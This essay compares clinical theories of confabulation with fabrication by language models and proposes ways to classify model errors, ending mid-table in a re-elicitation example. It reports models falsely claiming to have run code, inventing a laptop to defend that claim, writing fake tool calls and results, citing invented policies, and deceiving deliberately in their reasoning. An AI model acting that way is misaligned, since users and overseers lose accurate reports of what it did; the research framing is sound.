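One of Moscovitch's patients, HW, was a 61-year-old man with extensive damage to both frontal lobes. He had been married for over 30 years, but he said he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest 32. He laughed and added, "Not bad for 4 months!" When the interviewer asked how this was possible, he said that he and his wife had adopted the children.

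Moscovitch calls the four-month marriage a primary confabulation and the adoptions secondary ones, which HW probably made up to reconcile the marriage with his grown-up children. HW's case only partly fits the theory. He noticed the contradiction himself and agreed that his story was a little strange, but he still believed it. His checking seems to have detected the problem without making him give up the false memory.

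If confabulation comes from faults in searching memory and checking the results, it should affect general knowledge as well as personal memories. Moscovitch and Melo found in 1997 that confabulating patients gave more false details than others about both personal experiences and historical events when prompted with a cue word. Gilboa and colleagues (2006) had patients retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Nahum and colleagues report that the researchers classed patients as confabulators if they had acted inappropriately, and that the confabulators got more details of the stories wrong.

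A failure of reality filtering does not easily explain this result, because a patient who misremembers a detail of *Cinderella* has not mistaken an old duty for a current one. Either something besides reality filtering had also failed in these patients, or the false details and the inappropriate acts had separate causes.

Evidence from direct questions gives less support to the strategic retrieval explanation. In the 2012 study, patients who acted on false memories gave an average of 1.3 confabulated answers to general knowledge questions, compared with 0.5 for the other patients, but the difference was not significant. Nahum and colleagues also cite an earlier case of a patient who was extremely confused about reality but made no such errors. However, retelling a whole story requires more searching than answering a factual question, so the two kinds of test may not be comparable.

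Strategic retrieval is the most detailed version of the older idea that spontaneous confabulation requires frontal lobe dysfunction as well as amnesia. Kopelman's 1987 paper also favoured this idea. The 1996 study counts against a simple form of it. Spontaneous confabulators did no worse than the other amnesic patients on common tests of frontal function, which were listing words, inventing designs, and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

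Moscovitch had already pointed out that such tests mainly detect damage to the sides of the frontal lobes, while confabulation usually follows damage to their lower and inner parts. This defence is reasonable, but it means that normal scores on those tests can't refute the theory.

The evidence of a frontal contribution is stronger for momentary confabulation. Nahum and colleagues used the trail-making test, in which people first connect numbers in order and then alternate between numbers and letters. The extra time the second part takes measures how easily someone switches between tasks. Patients who needed more extra time gave more confabulated answers in the Confabulation Battery, with a correlation of 0.86. The man who said he was a spy took 405 seconds over the second part and confabulated more than anyone else, so he may account for some of this correlation. The causes of confabulation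 in Alzheimer's disease are less clear. *Relationships Between Confabulations and Mental Time Travel in Alzheimer's Disease* reports no consensus on the cognitive causes and points out that the frontal explanation originally came from patients with a different kind of damage.

The location of the damage doesn't help much in choosing between strategic retrieval and reality filtering. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain-damaged patients, links confabulation to the rear part of the lower, inner frontal lobe, and both theories place their process in roughly this region.

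Recordings from healthy people nevertheless suggest that the processes are different. Schnider's group compared the picture test with a task that Gilboa and colleagues had used, in which people must notice that a picture merely resembles an earlier one. Both tasks produced an electrical response at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with opposite polarity. Some patients fail both kinds of test, and Schnider accepts that both failures may contribute to their confabulation. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing models, goes further by presenting the latest version of strategic retrieval as a way to integrate the others.

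### A disturbed sense of personal time

Dalla Barba proposes that confabulation is a disturbance of "temporal consciousness", the ability to remember one's own past, be oriented in the present and foresee one's own future. This ability is different from knowing facts about time. An amnesic patient may know who the president is and who used to be president, yet have no experience of remembering yesterday.

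In Dalla Barba and La Corte's version of the theory, single events leave less stable traces in the brain than habits do. A patient who tries to remember an event whose trace is lost or out of reach may recall a habit instead and mistake it for a particular event. A hospital patient who describes yesterday as a day at work, followed by dinner at home "as usual", has made this mistake. A 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome may have made it too when she said that her illness began with a sore throat that kept her home from school, and that her mother had called the doctor.

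Researchers can test one of the theory's predictions without knowing anything about a patient's life. Serra and colleagues, who worked with Dalla Barba, showed patients some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to judge that they had seen the repeated items only once, while amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this error. In another study by the group, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or implausible, which also fits the theory.

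A few confabulations don't fit the theory so easily. MG, a patient waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted. The friend did not exist, and there was no sign that MG had ever made such a visit. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit suits the situation, the patient infers the most plausible explanation for it. This may be right, but it adds a second mechanism, which looks rather like filling a gap.

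Dalla Barba and La Corte also hold that temporal consciousness depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming new memories. They predict that a patient whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides should have amnesia but not confabulate. Confabulation may occur if at least part of the hippocampus survives and receives distorted information from damaged areas elsewhere. They cite a review of 79 cases of confabulation, none with damage to the hippocampus, and another 28 patients whose hippocampi were normal.

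Schnider rejects this prediction and argues that even extensive damage to the hippocampus does not protect against confabulation. One case was a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the inflammation was severe only on the left side and mild on the right, so the case is compatible with their prediction. But the prediction is hard to test, because few patients lose both hippocampi completely, and the theory can attribute confabulation to any tissue that survives.

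Dalla Barba and La Corte also object on philosophical grounds that strategic retrieval and reality filtering both assume a little person in the frontal lobe who inspects memories and passes on only the true ones. The objection has some merit against strategic retrieval, which involves goals, searches and evaluations, but less against reality filtering, because the extinction it relies on is simple enough to occur in fruit flies and sea slugs.

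The temporal theory has a different weakness for classification. It explains why a patient might believe that a child needs feeding, but not why one patient packs a suitcase while another only answers questions wrongly. Dalla Barba and La Corte consider the content of provoked and spontaneous confabulations much the same, and suggest that the site of damage may affect which form appears. Schnider considers the temporal theory compatible with reality filtering, but only for patients who confuse past and present reality.

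### Motivated content

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues have proposed that patients' wishes influence what they confabulate. On this view, amnesia leaves a person with incomplete memories, and motivation biases recall towards pleasant ones. Confabulations should therefore be more pleasant, on average, than the truth. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016) cites two studies that found a positive bias, one by Fotopoulou's group in the content of confabulations and one by Alkathiri and colleagues in confabulating patients' false recall and false recognition.

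Some confabulations are very unpleasant. One man thought he had to arrange his wife and daughter's funeral, and Korsakoff had described a similar case more than a century earlier. The man who wanted to arrange a deer hunt, a pleasant enough idea, also went to a doctor because he was deeply worried that he would not get leave from military duties the next day. Such cases don't refute a claim about averages, but they do show that a confabulation need not serve a wish. Most spontaneous confabulators seem to act out ordinary routines, such as business meetings and family obligations, which are neither especially pleasant nor unpleasant.

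Liverani and colleagues tested whether positive emotion affects reality filtering. They gave 19 healthy people a version of the two-run picture test with 240 photographs, half neutral and half positive. The participants responded a little more slowly and less accurately to the positive pictures, but the electrical response associated with reality filtering appeared to the same degree for both kinds.

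The experiment is a limited test of the motivational theory because a pleasant photograph of a landscape is not something the viewer wishes were true, and none of the participants had brain damage. Liverani and colleagues accept that motivation may influence what patients confabulate and how much they want to talk about it. Both theories could then be correct. Motivation could help determine which false idea comes to mind, and failed reality filtering could explain why the patient acts on it.

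### Gap filling

The oldest explanation is that patients make things up to cover gaps in their memory, perhaps out of embarrassment. If so, they should do it for any kind of gap. Schnider and colleagues tested this in 1996 by asking patients about things that do not exist, which guaranteed a gap because nobody could know the answer.

The questionnaire had 30 questions about people, places and rare words. Half were genuine, such as "Who is Prince Charles?" and "What is a gazelle?", and half were fake, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" The examiner gave no hints and only told people to answer as well as they could. Healthy controls answered an average of 0.8 fake questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2, and the other amnesic patients 1.1. The differences were not significant (*p* = 0.50), and the number of fake questions patients answered was not significantly related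 to their intrusions.

The spontaneous confabulators' average of 3.2 is four times the controls' average, but only five of them took the questionnaire, so the lack of significance is weak evidence on its own. The individual results are more informative. Two of the five answered no fake questions, and another two gave nearly all of the group's answers. The woman with the suitcase, whom the researchers considered the most severe spontaneous confabulator, was not one of the latter two. Spontaneous confabulation therefore does not require a strong tendency to fill gaps, although some patients may have one.

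Mercer and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1977 using a more leading method. They collected questions to which patients had said "I don't know". In a second session, they falsely told the patients that they had answered these questions but that the examiner had forgotten to write the answers down. Patients who confabulated more were no more likely to supply an answer.

In the 2012 study, however, Nahum and colleagues gave a similar questionnaire and found that the number of fake questions patients answered was strongly correlated with their confabulated answers in the Confabulation Battery (*R* = 0.69). The correlation was still 0.59 when the researchers left out the battery's general-knowledge questions. They concluded that a tendency to fill gaps, whether conscious or not, explains some momentary confabulations. The tendency did not distinguish the patients who acted on false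 memories from the others.

This correlation depends heavily on one person. Nahum and colleagues list both scores for 15 patients. The man who said he was a spy confabulated most in the battery and also answered the most fake questions (five). Recalculating the correlation without him gives about 0.30, which could easily be due to chance among 14 patients. Eleven of the 15 answered no fake questions, although they all confabulated in the battery. Gap filling may well contribute to momentary confabulation in a few patients, but these data don't show that it does in general.

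Even when patients fill gaps, embarrassment may not be the reason. Arnold Pick suggested in 1921 that the brain fills gaps in memory automatically, much as it fills in the blind spot in each eye. The fake questions cannot distinguish this from a deliberate attempt to save face. Moscovitch considers most confabulating patients with brain injuries too indifferent to their condition to be defending themselves against anxiety. He accepts that HW's story about the adoptions looks like an attempt to fill a gap, but notes that this does not explain why HW initially said he had been married for four months.

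### Intrusions and the width of the search

Neither gap filling nor a failure of reality filtering explained the intrusions in the 1996 study. Patients with more intrusions tended to list more words in a fluency test (a correlation of 0.51), and the relation persisted when Schnider and colleagues added 12 more patients. The researchers had expected the opposite, that patients with worse frontal function would have more intrusions. Patients with more intrusions also recalled more of the correct words from the list after a delay (0.76) and were better at recognising them (0.72).

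Schnider and colleagues suggest that some patients produce more intrusions because they search their weak memory more widely than others. A better memory is probably not the cause, since healthy people would then have the most intrusions. Suppose that two patients remember a shopping list equally poorly. One reports only the words that seem certain, and gets two right and none wrong. The other reports every word that comes to mind, and gets four right and ten wrong. The wider search produces both more correct words and more intrusions.

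This would explain why the woman from the road accident, who had many intrusions, also recalled 11 of the 16 words on the fifth attempt, while the woman with the suitcase, who had no intrusions, recalled five. A wide search would also be likely to find words from other tests, as the search by the woman from the road accident did. The proposal is close to Kopelman's view of provoked confabulation as a normal response to a faulty memory.

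The 2012 study did not reproduce the pattern. Intrusions had almost no relation to delayed recall (0.09) or to the number of words that patients could list (0.08), and no significant relation to anything else the researchers measured. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that their results give the idea no specific support, though they still consider it a possible explanation. Healthy people also produce more intrusions when something interferes with their learning of the list, which is some indirect evidence that weak memories matter. But neither study measured how widely patients searched. A more direct test would ask the same patients to report only words they were sure of on one occasion and to guess freely on another. If the proposal is right, guessing should increase both the correct words and the intrusions.

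## Sorting model fabrications into spontaneous and provoked

A language model produces text only in response to an input, so in one sense a prompt provokes every fabrication. The distinction is useful only if "provoked" means something narrower than "produced in response to an input". Clinicians have a milder version of this problem. Nahum and colleagues describe momentary confabulations as responses to questions "or other situations inciting a comment", and almost any conversation is such a situation.

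A model is easier to classify than a patient in one respect. A log can record every word the model received, including the developer's instructions and the output of any tools, whereas nobody can list everything that the woman with the suitcase had seen and heard that morning. Under the trigger criterion, a fabrication can therefore count as unprovoked if the log contains no request for it and no text that presupposes it.

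Two other criteria are possible. A fabrication is spontaneous under the style criterion if it is confident and elaborate, whatever the prompt asked for. It is spontaneous under the action criterion if an agent acts on it, as in Schnider's rule for patients.

The trigger criterion keeps the ordinary meaning of "spontaneous" and "provoked". The style criterion is easy to measure, since a program can score thousands of answers without anyone reading the prompts. The action criterion has the best clinical support, because patients who act on false memories are the ones who do badly on tests of reality filtering. It also identifies the fabrications that can do damage before anybody reads them.

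### Trigger

One answer can contain several statements with different triggers, so a coder has to label each statement rather than the whole answer. Suppose a user asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and a model replies that George Eliot wrote it and finished it in Florence. The model names the right author but adds a false detail about Florence that the user didn't ask for.

A workable procedure has five steps:

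1. Split the answer into separate factual statements and mark the false or unsupported ones.
2. Collect everything the model received beforehand, including the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and tool output.
3. If this input asked for the kind of information that the false statement supplies, code the statement as provoked by a question.
4. If the input referred to something that does not exist, and the statement goes along with it, code it as provoked by a presupposition.
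5. Otherwise, delete the statement and reread the answer. If the answer still does everything the input asked, code the statement as spontaneous.

Wrong answers to direct questions are easy to classify as provoked. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) gave models a short puzzle that states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. Many models got it wrong. The persuasive explanations they often added to support the wrong number are harder to classify. Some of these appealed to social norms, and many models expressed great confidence in their solution. Some prompts told the model to double-check its work, which comes close to asking for such reassurance. Where the prompt asked only for a number, a false claim about social norms would count as spontaneous, because the answer would be complete without it.

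The null-shot prompt from 2024, an early example of a presupposition, refers to a section that does not exist. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* likens this to provoked confabulation and suggests that models "may honestly believe" that the section exists. The comparison of triggers is apt, but the evidence doesn't support the suggestion about belief, because a model that ignored the missing section and did the task could write the same answer as one that "believed" in it. By the trigger criterion, there is a fabrication to classify only if the answer states something false, for instance about what the section contained.

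The same thing happens in working systems when their tools are unavailable. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent that helps engineers choose settings for a form of metal 3D printing, normally by calling a predictive model. Its developers ran the agent 725 times without its tools, and it never stated that it could not reach them. It wrote a fake tool call in 80.4% of runs, and in 17.5% it also wrote a fake result, such as a "spatter index of 1.41" with a confidence interval.

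When the developers also tried a neutral prompt, the fake tool calls disappeared, but 90% of the answers to 505 requests for the predictive model's outputs still gave numbers, verdicts on defects or recommended settings. Only 5% presented these as the output of a model or database. The neutral prompt therefore changed the form of the fabrications much more than their frequency. A coder would label the fake tool calls as provoked by a presupposition, since the agent's usual instructions presumably describe the tools, and the numbers as provoked by a question. A claim that the numbers came from a database would be spontaneous, unless the user had mentioned one.

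Tool output can also be a trigger. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) built 1,024 tasks in which a model had to call a tool that was certain to return nothing usable. When the instructions resembled those of a deployed product, they classed 14.1% of responses as dishonest, meaning that the model either stated a value the tool had not supplied or declined and cited an invented policy or limitation.

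When the tool reported an error, the rate was zero. When it reported "ok" but returned an unusable value, such as one that was blacked out, corrupted or empty, the rate reached 45.3%. Changing the instructions made less difference. The rate was 10.2% under a neutral prompt and 24.7% under the prompt that ships with CrewAI, a popular program for building agents. The word "ok" works like a false presupposition because it implies that there is a value to report. Someone who read only the user's question and the final answer would not see the "ok", so the second step of the procedure covers the whole input.

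Some researchers already sort fabrications partly by what triggers them. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar had three cognitive science students label 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They divide what they call confabulations into eight categories. Several, including false presupposition, demand for precision, appeal to authority and the induction of a false memory, describe something in the prompt. "Neutral confabulation" looks like the closest category to spontaneous confabulation.

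The students found confabulation in 59% of the responses, but the researchers had designed the prompts to elicit it, so this is not the rate in everyday use. The prompts averaged 29 words and the responses 564 tokens, which left plenty of room for false details that nobody had requested. The 59% is a share of responses, so it does not measure how many such details there were.

Agreement between the students was 0.82 (where 1 is perfect) for their combined judgement and 0.61 for a single student. The lower figure is roughly what to expect with only one coder. Česnik and colleagues also found some categories hard to separate in borderline cases.

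Their study belongs to a project that compares model fabrications with human cognition. In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) go further and propose giving people and models parallel versions of one test. They start from a well-known memory experiment in which people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and then wrongly remember "sleep". The new test would use ambiguous or misleading cues about long-term memories, so that participants would have to check what came to mind. Šardi and Repovš expect models to confabulate more when prompts are vaguer.

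Giving people and models the same test would allow a fairer comparison than the usual one between patients in a clinic and models on a benchmark. However, it could only cover provoked confabulation, because the test's cues would elicit every error. Schnider notes that an examiner can provoke confabulations in healthy people by pressing them for details of a poorly remembered holiday, whereas the confusion about reality behind spontaneous confabulation occurs only after brain damage. If the volunteers are healthy, the test will therefore have no human cases of the spontaneous form to compare with a model's.

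### Action

In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published tests of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. According to a summary on the developer site SegmentFault, o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running Python code, and then justified these claims when users asked questions. A request for a random prime number was enough to produce this behaviour. Transluce also found it in the related models o3-mini and o1.

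*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) later measured how often agents fabricate tool use in runs where they get a task wrong. Across 13 models, the share of these runs with fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model.

Much of the variation came from the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, so a fabrication rate of this kind describes the model and harness together. The model was supposed to write an action, wait for the result and then answer. Among the failed runs by commercial models, 469 contained no tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written the action and the final answer together. The harness did not stop the model after the action, and it gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the run without carrying out the action. The answer stated whatever result the model had predicted. Qwen2.5-14B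 called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its own built-in format.

In all these cases, the model gave a false report about an action. A model that falsely reports running code has not yet acted on that claim, unlike the woman with the suitcase, who acted on hers. It more closely resembles the patient in Bern who described unrealistic plans but never tried to carry them out.

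An agent without tools could not meet the action criterion, just as a paralysed patient could not. The absence of action in the 725 runs of AgentAM is therefore no evidence that the fabrications were provoked.

Checking whether a report is false is the easier part of the problem. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) does this by fixing the evidence in advance: each task gives the model a set record of a failed tool call, and the examiner's notes list the evidence a genuine completion would require. The examiner can then compare the final report with what the agent observed, no matter which tools it chose or how often it retried. A report counts as a "false success" if it claims without evidence that an unavailable action or task succeeded. Unsupported claims became much rarer when the instructions required the model to report its evidence in a structured way, and most responses were still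 useful. This method could identify the false statements for any of the three criteria, but it does not show whether an agent relies on them later.

The closest parallel to the suitcase comes from agents that keep a memory of past attempts. *Honest Lying* (Dixit et al., 2026) examines a design in which an agent that fails a task writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and stores it for the next attempt. If the diagnosis is false, the next attempt starts from a false account of the past. Dixit and colleagues replaced these diagnoses with signs of failure that a program extracted from the record of the attempt. This raised mentions of the correct object from 0% to 86% in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents find and move objects. The agent then solved 3 of 16 environments that the paper calls "frozen".

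Solving three of 16 is a modest gain, so false memories were probably not the only obstacle. But the result is the right kind of evidence for the action criterion, because changing the contents of the agent's memory changed its behaviour.

Without such a test, the criterion is too easy to meet. A model's own words become part of its input, so every false statement has some influence on what it writes next. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla) cites this reuse as a growing risk in long conversations and in agents. To test for more than this influence, a researcher could stop the agent just after the false statement and rerun it from there many times, keeping the statement in half the runs and replacing it with a correct one in the other half. If the next tool call or file edit reliably differs between the two halves, the agent was acting on the fabrication.

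Confabulation by definition involves no intention to deceive, but some model fabrications may be deliberate. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini requests beyond its abilities, such as working through a program exactly as written and stating the result. They report that the reasoning such models write before answering frequently reveals intentional deception. For models that write no such reasoning, they consider it unclear whether a fabrication comes from hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deceit. Where a model's reasoning is available, a coder should read it before choosing a label. If it contains a plan to mislead the user, neither "spontaneous" nor "provoked" applies.

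### Style

*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, is the most direct attempt to apply Kopelman's categories to a language model, and it uses the style criterion. It points out that a model that refuses two-thirds of a benchmark's questions can have the same accuracy as one that confidently makes up answers to two-thirds. The paper uses Kopelman's 1987 distinction to describe this difference in behavior. It treats spontaneous confabulation as confident, elaborate and internally coherent, and provoked confabulation as briefer wrong answers to direct questions.

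| Feature attributed to Kopelman | Measure used for the model |
|---|---|
| Confident delivery | Entropy of the token probabilities (low entropy suggests confidence) |
| Narrative scaffolding | Elaboration ratio |
| Failed self-monitoring | Gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence |

Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it gives the name with low entropy, adds a paragraph about how Sydney became the capital, and reports near certainty, these measures suggest a spontaneous fabrication. Answering only "Sydney" and reporting little confidence would suggest a provoked one.

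The researchers applied the measures to 200 answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, to trivia questions from TriviaQA. They compared answers with the model's reasoning switched on and off, and sorted them into six categories. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question. The researchers classified 29% of these answers as spontaneous confabulations, 37% as provoked confabulations and 17% as correct, and the rest fell into the other categories. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and answered only 3% correctly. The paper describes the effect of turning reasoning on as a change from "refuser to confabulator".

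That change is large, and a reader who saw only the rise in accuracy from 3% to 17% would miss it. But counting refusals, correct answers and wrong answers would show it just as well as the clinical terms do. Those terms add only the division of the wrong answers into 29% and 37%, which is the least certain part of the result. The difference of 8 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 11 points even if all 200 answers had come from the reasoning condition, and about 16 points with 100 answers per condition.

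The measures may also interfere with each other. If "actual confidence" comes from the token probabilities, a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer and reports high confidence has low entropy, which suggests the spontaneous type, but only a small gap between reported and actual confidence, which suggests good self-monitoring. Switching on reasoning could also raise the elaboration ratio for correct and incorrect answers alike, if the ratio includes the long text a reasoning model writes before it answers.

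All three measures are continuous, so the percentages also depend on where the researchers put the cut-offs. Clinicians have the same difficulty. Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016), in *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, acknowledge that they had to decide arbitrarily which wrong answers to call confabulations. For questions about time, they set exact limits: a wrong year counted only if it was off by more than five years, and a wrong hour only if it was off by more than four hours. For other questions, they relied on four raters to recognise "major discrepancies", and the raters agreed on every answer. Anyone who uses the style scheme should state the cut-offs and check how much the split between spontaneous and provoked shifts when the cut-offs change.

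### Is elaboration a sign of spontaneity?

Every question in the experiment was a direct trivia question, so all the wrong answers count as provoked under the trigger criterion, including the 29% that the scheme classifies as spontaneous. The best defence of the scheme is that long answers have more room for unrequested false details, so elaboration might be a rough guide to spontaneous statements within an answer. But a ratio that measures only length would not distinguish true additions from false ones.

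Kopelman's wording gives the scheme little support. In a passage quoted by Dalla Barba and colleagues, Kopelman describes spontaneous confabulation as an "incoherent and context-free retrieval of memories and associations". *The Character of Confabulation* calls it internally *coherent*, which is nearly the opposite. The quoted definition also does not include confidence or length. The definition of the provoked form concerns the trigger. *Confabulation Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry*, in Psychiatric Times, describes provoked confabulations under experimental conditions as errors "made in response to a challenge to memory".

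The emphasis on elaboration seems to come from Berlyne's description of fantastic confabulation. Kopelman later renamed the category "spontaneous", but many later authors kept Berlyne's description. Schnider complained in 2003 that these authors confuse what triggers a confabulation with how elaborate it is.

Clinical evidence better supports the other two features, but doesn't tie them specifically to the spontaneous form. Schnider required spontaneous confabulators to seem convinced of their stories, and took their actions as proof that they were. But the 45-year-old deer hunter also appeared convinced that the wrong words he produced in a memory test had been on the list, and those were provoked confabulations. Moscovitch's theory of strategic retrieval, which centers on failed self-monitoring, is meant to explain confabulation in general.

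Coherence does not help sort fabrications into the two types either. Moscovitch observes that confabulated stories are coherent and commonplace as often as they are fantastic. Dalla Barba and colleagues followed 13 severe confabulators for about a year. Less than 2% of the patients' confabulations were extremely bizarre, while 36% to 37% were ordinary habits that the patients mistook for particular events.

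The Bern patients show how badly the two criteria can disagree. Schnider and colleagues saw nothing grandiose or elaborate in the deer hunter's stories, while the woman who never acted on her unrealistic plans told bizarre ones. Judged by elaboration alone, the two would swap categories. (Confidence would not settle her case, since nobody could tell from her behaviour whether she believed what she said.)

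The scheme's developers could reply that a chatbot cannot wander around a ward as a patient can, and that its style is what misleads users. This is a good reason to measure style, and there is some evidence that a narrative style is a sign that an answer may be false. Sui and colleagues compared about 44,000 "hallucinated" and accurate texts and found that each one-point rise in a storytelling score multiplied the odds that a text was hallucinated by about 1.9. But a false answer in a narrative style is not necessarily unprovoked, so its style is not a reason to call it "spontaneous".

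Schnider objected that elaboration and a lack of prompting need not go together. We don't yet know whether they do in language models, but researchers could easily test this. They could label false statements by trigger, score the same statements for style without looking at the prompts, and see whether the unrequested ones are more elaborate and more confident. A strong relation would justify using style as an easy substitute for trigger.

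### How reliable are the labels?

*The Character of Confabulation* reports that its automatic labels matched manual ones on 50 examples with a kappa of 0.71, which it calls substantial agreement. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, *pₑ*:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

If chance agreement was 0.25, a kappa of 0.71 means that the labels matched on about 78% of the examples, or 39 of the 50. The approximate standard error is

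√[*pₒ*(1 − *pₒ*) / (*n*(1 − *pₑ*)²)] = √[0.78 × 0.22 / (50 × 0.5625)] ≈ 0.078

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.86. By the usual rule of thumb, this stretches from "moderate" agreement to "almost perfect". If one or two categories dominated the sample and chance agreement was 0.5, the interval would be wider still, from 0.51 to 0.91.

The overall kappa covers all six categories, including refusals, which are easy to recognise, so it could also be high even if the program and the human often disagreed about which confabulations were spontaneous and which were provoked. If 20 of the 50 examples were spontaneous or provoked confabulations, and 8 of the 11 mismatches confused the two, kappa would still be 0.71, but the program and the human would agree on only 12 of those 20 examples, or 60%. A separate kappa for the spontaneous and provoked examples would show how well they agree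 on this distinction.

A high kappa would not show that the scheme measures spontaneity, because the person labelling the examples may also have been looking for confidence and elaboration. In that case, the kappa would show only that the program detects those features.

### One transcript, three labels

The criteria give conflicting classifications for one of the o3 conversations that SegmentFault summarises. The user asked o3 how it had measured the running time of some code and where the code had run. The model replied that it had measured the time outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over. It gave the specifications of a laptop that did not exist, a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory, running macOS 13.2 and Python 3.11.1 in the default power mode with no other heavy processes.

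By the trigger criterion, the laptop is a provoked fabrication, because the user asked where the code had run. The question also presupposed that the code had run, which o3 had implied earlier by claiming to have timed it. Whether that earlier claim was spontaneous or provoked depends on whether the user had asked for a timing. The smaller details are harder to classify. The chip and the Python version arguably belong in a proper answer about how someone measured a running time. The remark about other heavy processes probably goes beyond what the user asked, so a strict rater would label it spontaneous, though another rater might reasonably disagree.

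The whole reply looks spontaneous by the style criterion because it is specific, fluent and internally consistent, with no sign of doubt. This is a judgement by eye. Scoring the reply properly would require the token probabilities and a statement of confidence from o3.

The reply also resembles HW's secondary confabulation about adopting his children. *Stranger than Fiction* describes that confabulation as a defence of an earlier false claim against a challenge. Because a challenge is a kind of question, the comparison supports labelling the reply "provoked", even if it is elaborate.

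The reply is not spontaneous by the action criterion, because nothing in the exchange shows o3 acting on its "memory" of a laptop. It only claimed to have copied the numbers over. An agent with access to the user's files might have then changed a program's settings to suit an M1 Pro chip. The same fabrication would count as spontaneous if the agent would have left the settings alone without the invented laptop in its context.

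## Testing whether the model could have given the right answer

Classifications based on a fabrication's trigger, its style or the action that follows it don't show whether the model could have given the right answer. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may never have learned which city is the capital, or it may have learned "Canberra" and failed to produce it this time. The error looks the same either way, but a model that never learned the fact has to be given it, while one that did may answer correctly if the question is rephrased.

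### Lost and inaccessible memories

Neurologists have the same problem with patients who cannot name everyday objects. Some have lost their knowledge of the object, and others still have it but cannot retrieve it. *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* explains that Warrington and Shallice took variable performance as a sign of failed retrieval. If a patient can name a camel on some occasions but not others, the knowledge is probably still there.

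Roncero, Nikelski and colleagues (2020), in *The semantic storage loss score*, turned this kind of reasoning into a score. The patient first names a set of pictures. For each one the patient misses, the examiner gives the first two sounds of the word. If that doesn't help, the examiner says the whole word and asks the patient to point to the matching picture. Suppose a patient misses 20 pictures, names 10 of them with the cue, and points correctly to 8 of the remaining 10. The first two parts of the score are then 0.5 and 0.8. The third part comes from a general test of cognition. The score is the average of the three, and a low score suggests lost knowledge. Among 28 people with a progressive loss of language, those with the form that typically destroys word meanings had the lowest scores. Costa, Monaco and colleagues (2014), in *Free and Cued Recall Memory in Parkinson's Disease*, used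 cues similarly to test whether patients were failing to store new memories or to retrieve them.

A single confabulation can involve both failures. If a patient mistakes a habit for a memory of yesterday, as Dalla Barba and La Corte propose, the patient may have lost the memory of yesterday but still remembers the habit. The theory of strategic retrieval also attributes confabulation to a faulty search of memory rather than to missing memories.

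In language models, the two failures respond to different remedies. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three small models each question six times. They assumed that a model lacked the knowledge if the right answer never appeared, and had it if the right answer appeared every time. They then altered the prompts to induce errors on the questions the model had always answered correctly. Even a prompt asking for factual and precise answers could induce errors. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this prompt it answered "Arctic fox".

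The models answered 4% to 24% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model and prompt. Simhi and colleagues then added one sentence telling the model to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, but at most 3.2% of the errors that came from missing knowledge.

Researchers often skip this check. Of the 91 papers on hallucination that Kim and colleagues reviewed, about 15% also dealt with uncertainty and treated outside knowledge as at least part of the remedy. Most of those had never tested whether a different wording would remove the error.

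### The re-elicitation test

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a standard version of re-elicitation, which means asking the same question in other words or under other settings, without adding information, to see whether the right answer appears. The settings include the instructions that accompany the question and the parameters that control how the program picks tokens, such as temperature.

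Let *r*(*c*) be the model's reply under test condition *c*, where the conditions include the original prompt, *c*₀. Each reply is either correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. If *r*(*c*₀) is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question receives one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion (SI): *r*(*c*) is correct for at least one *c*.
- Expressed uncertainty (UNK): *r*(*c*) is correct for no *c*, and expresses uncertainty for at least one.
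- Confabulation (CF): *r*(*c*) is a wrong answer without any sign of doubt for every *c*.

Only the first and last count as hallucinations in this scheme.

One question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) asks for the famous band that made its debut at the Boardwalk club, which was Oasis. Suppose a model says "The Stone Roses", and an examiner then asks the question in ten other wordings, each in a new conversation. The replies here are invented.

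| Paraphrase | Reply |
|---|---|
| Which famous band gave its first concert at the Boardwalk club? | The Stone Roses |
| What famous band made its live debut at the Boardwalk club? | The Stone Roses |
| The Boardwalk club hosted the first gig of which famous band? | Joy Division |
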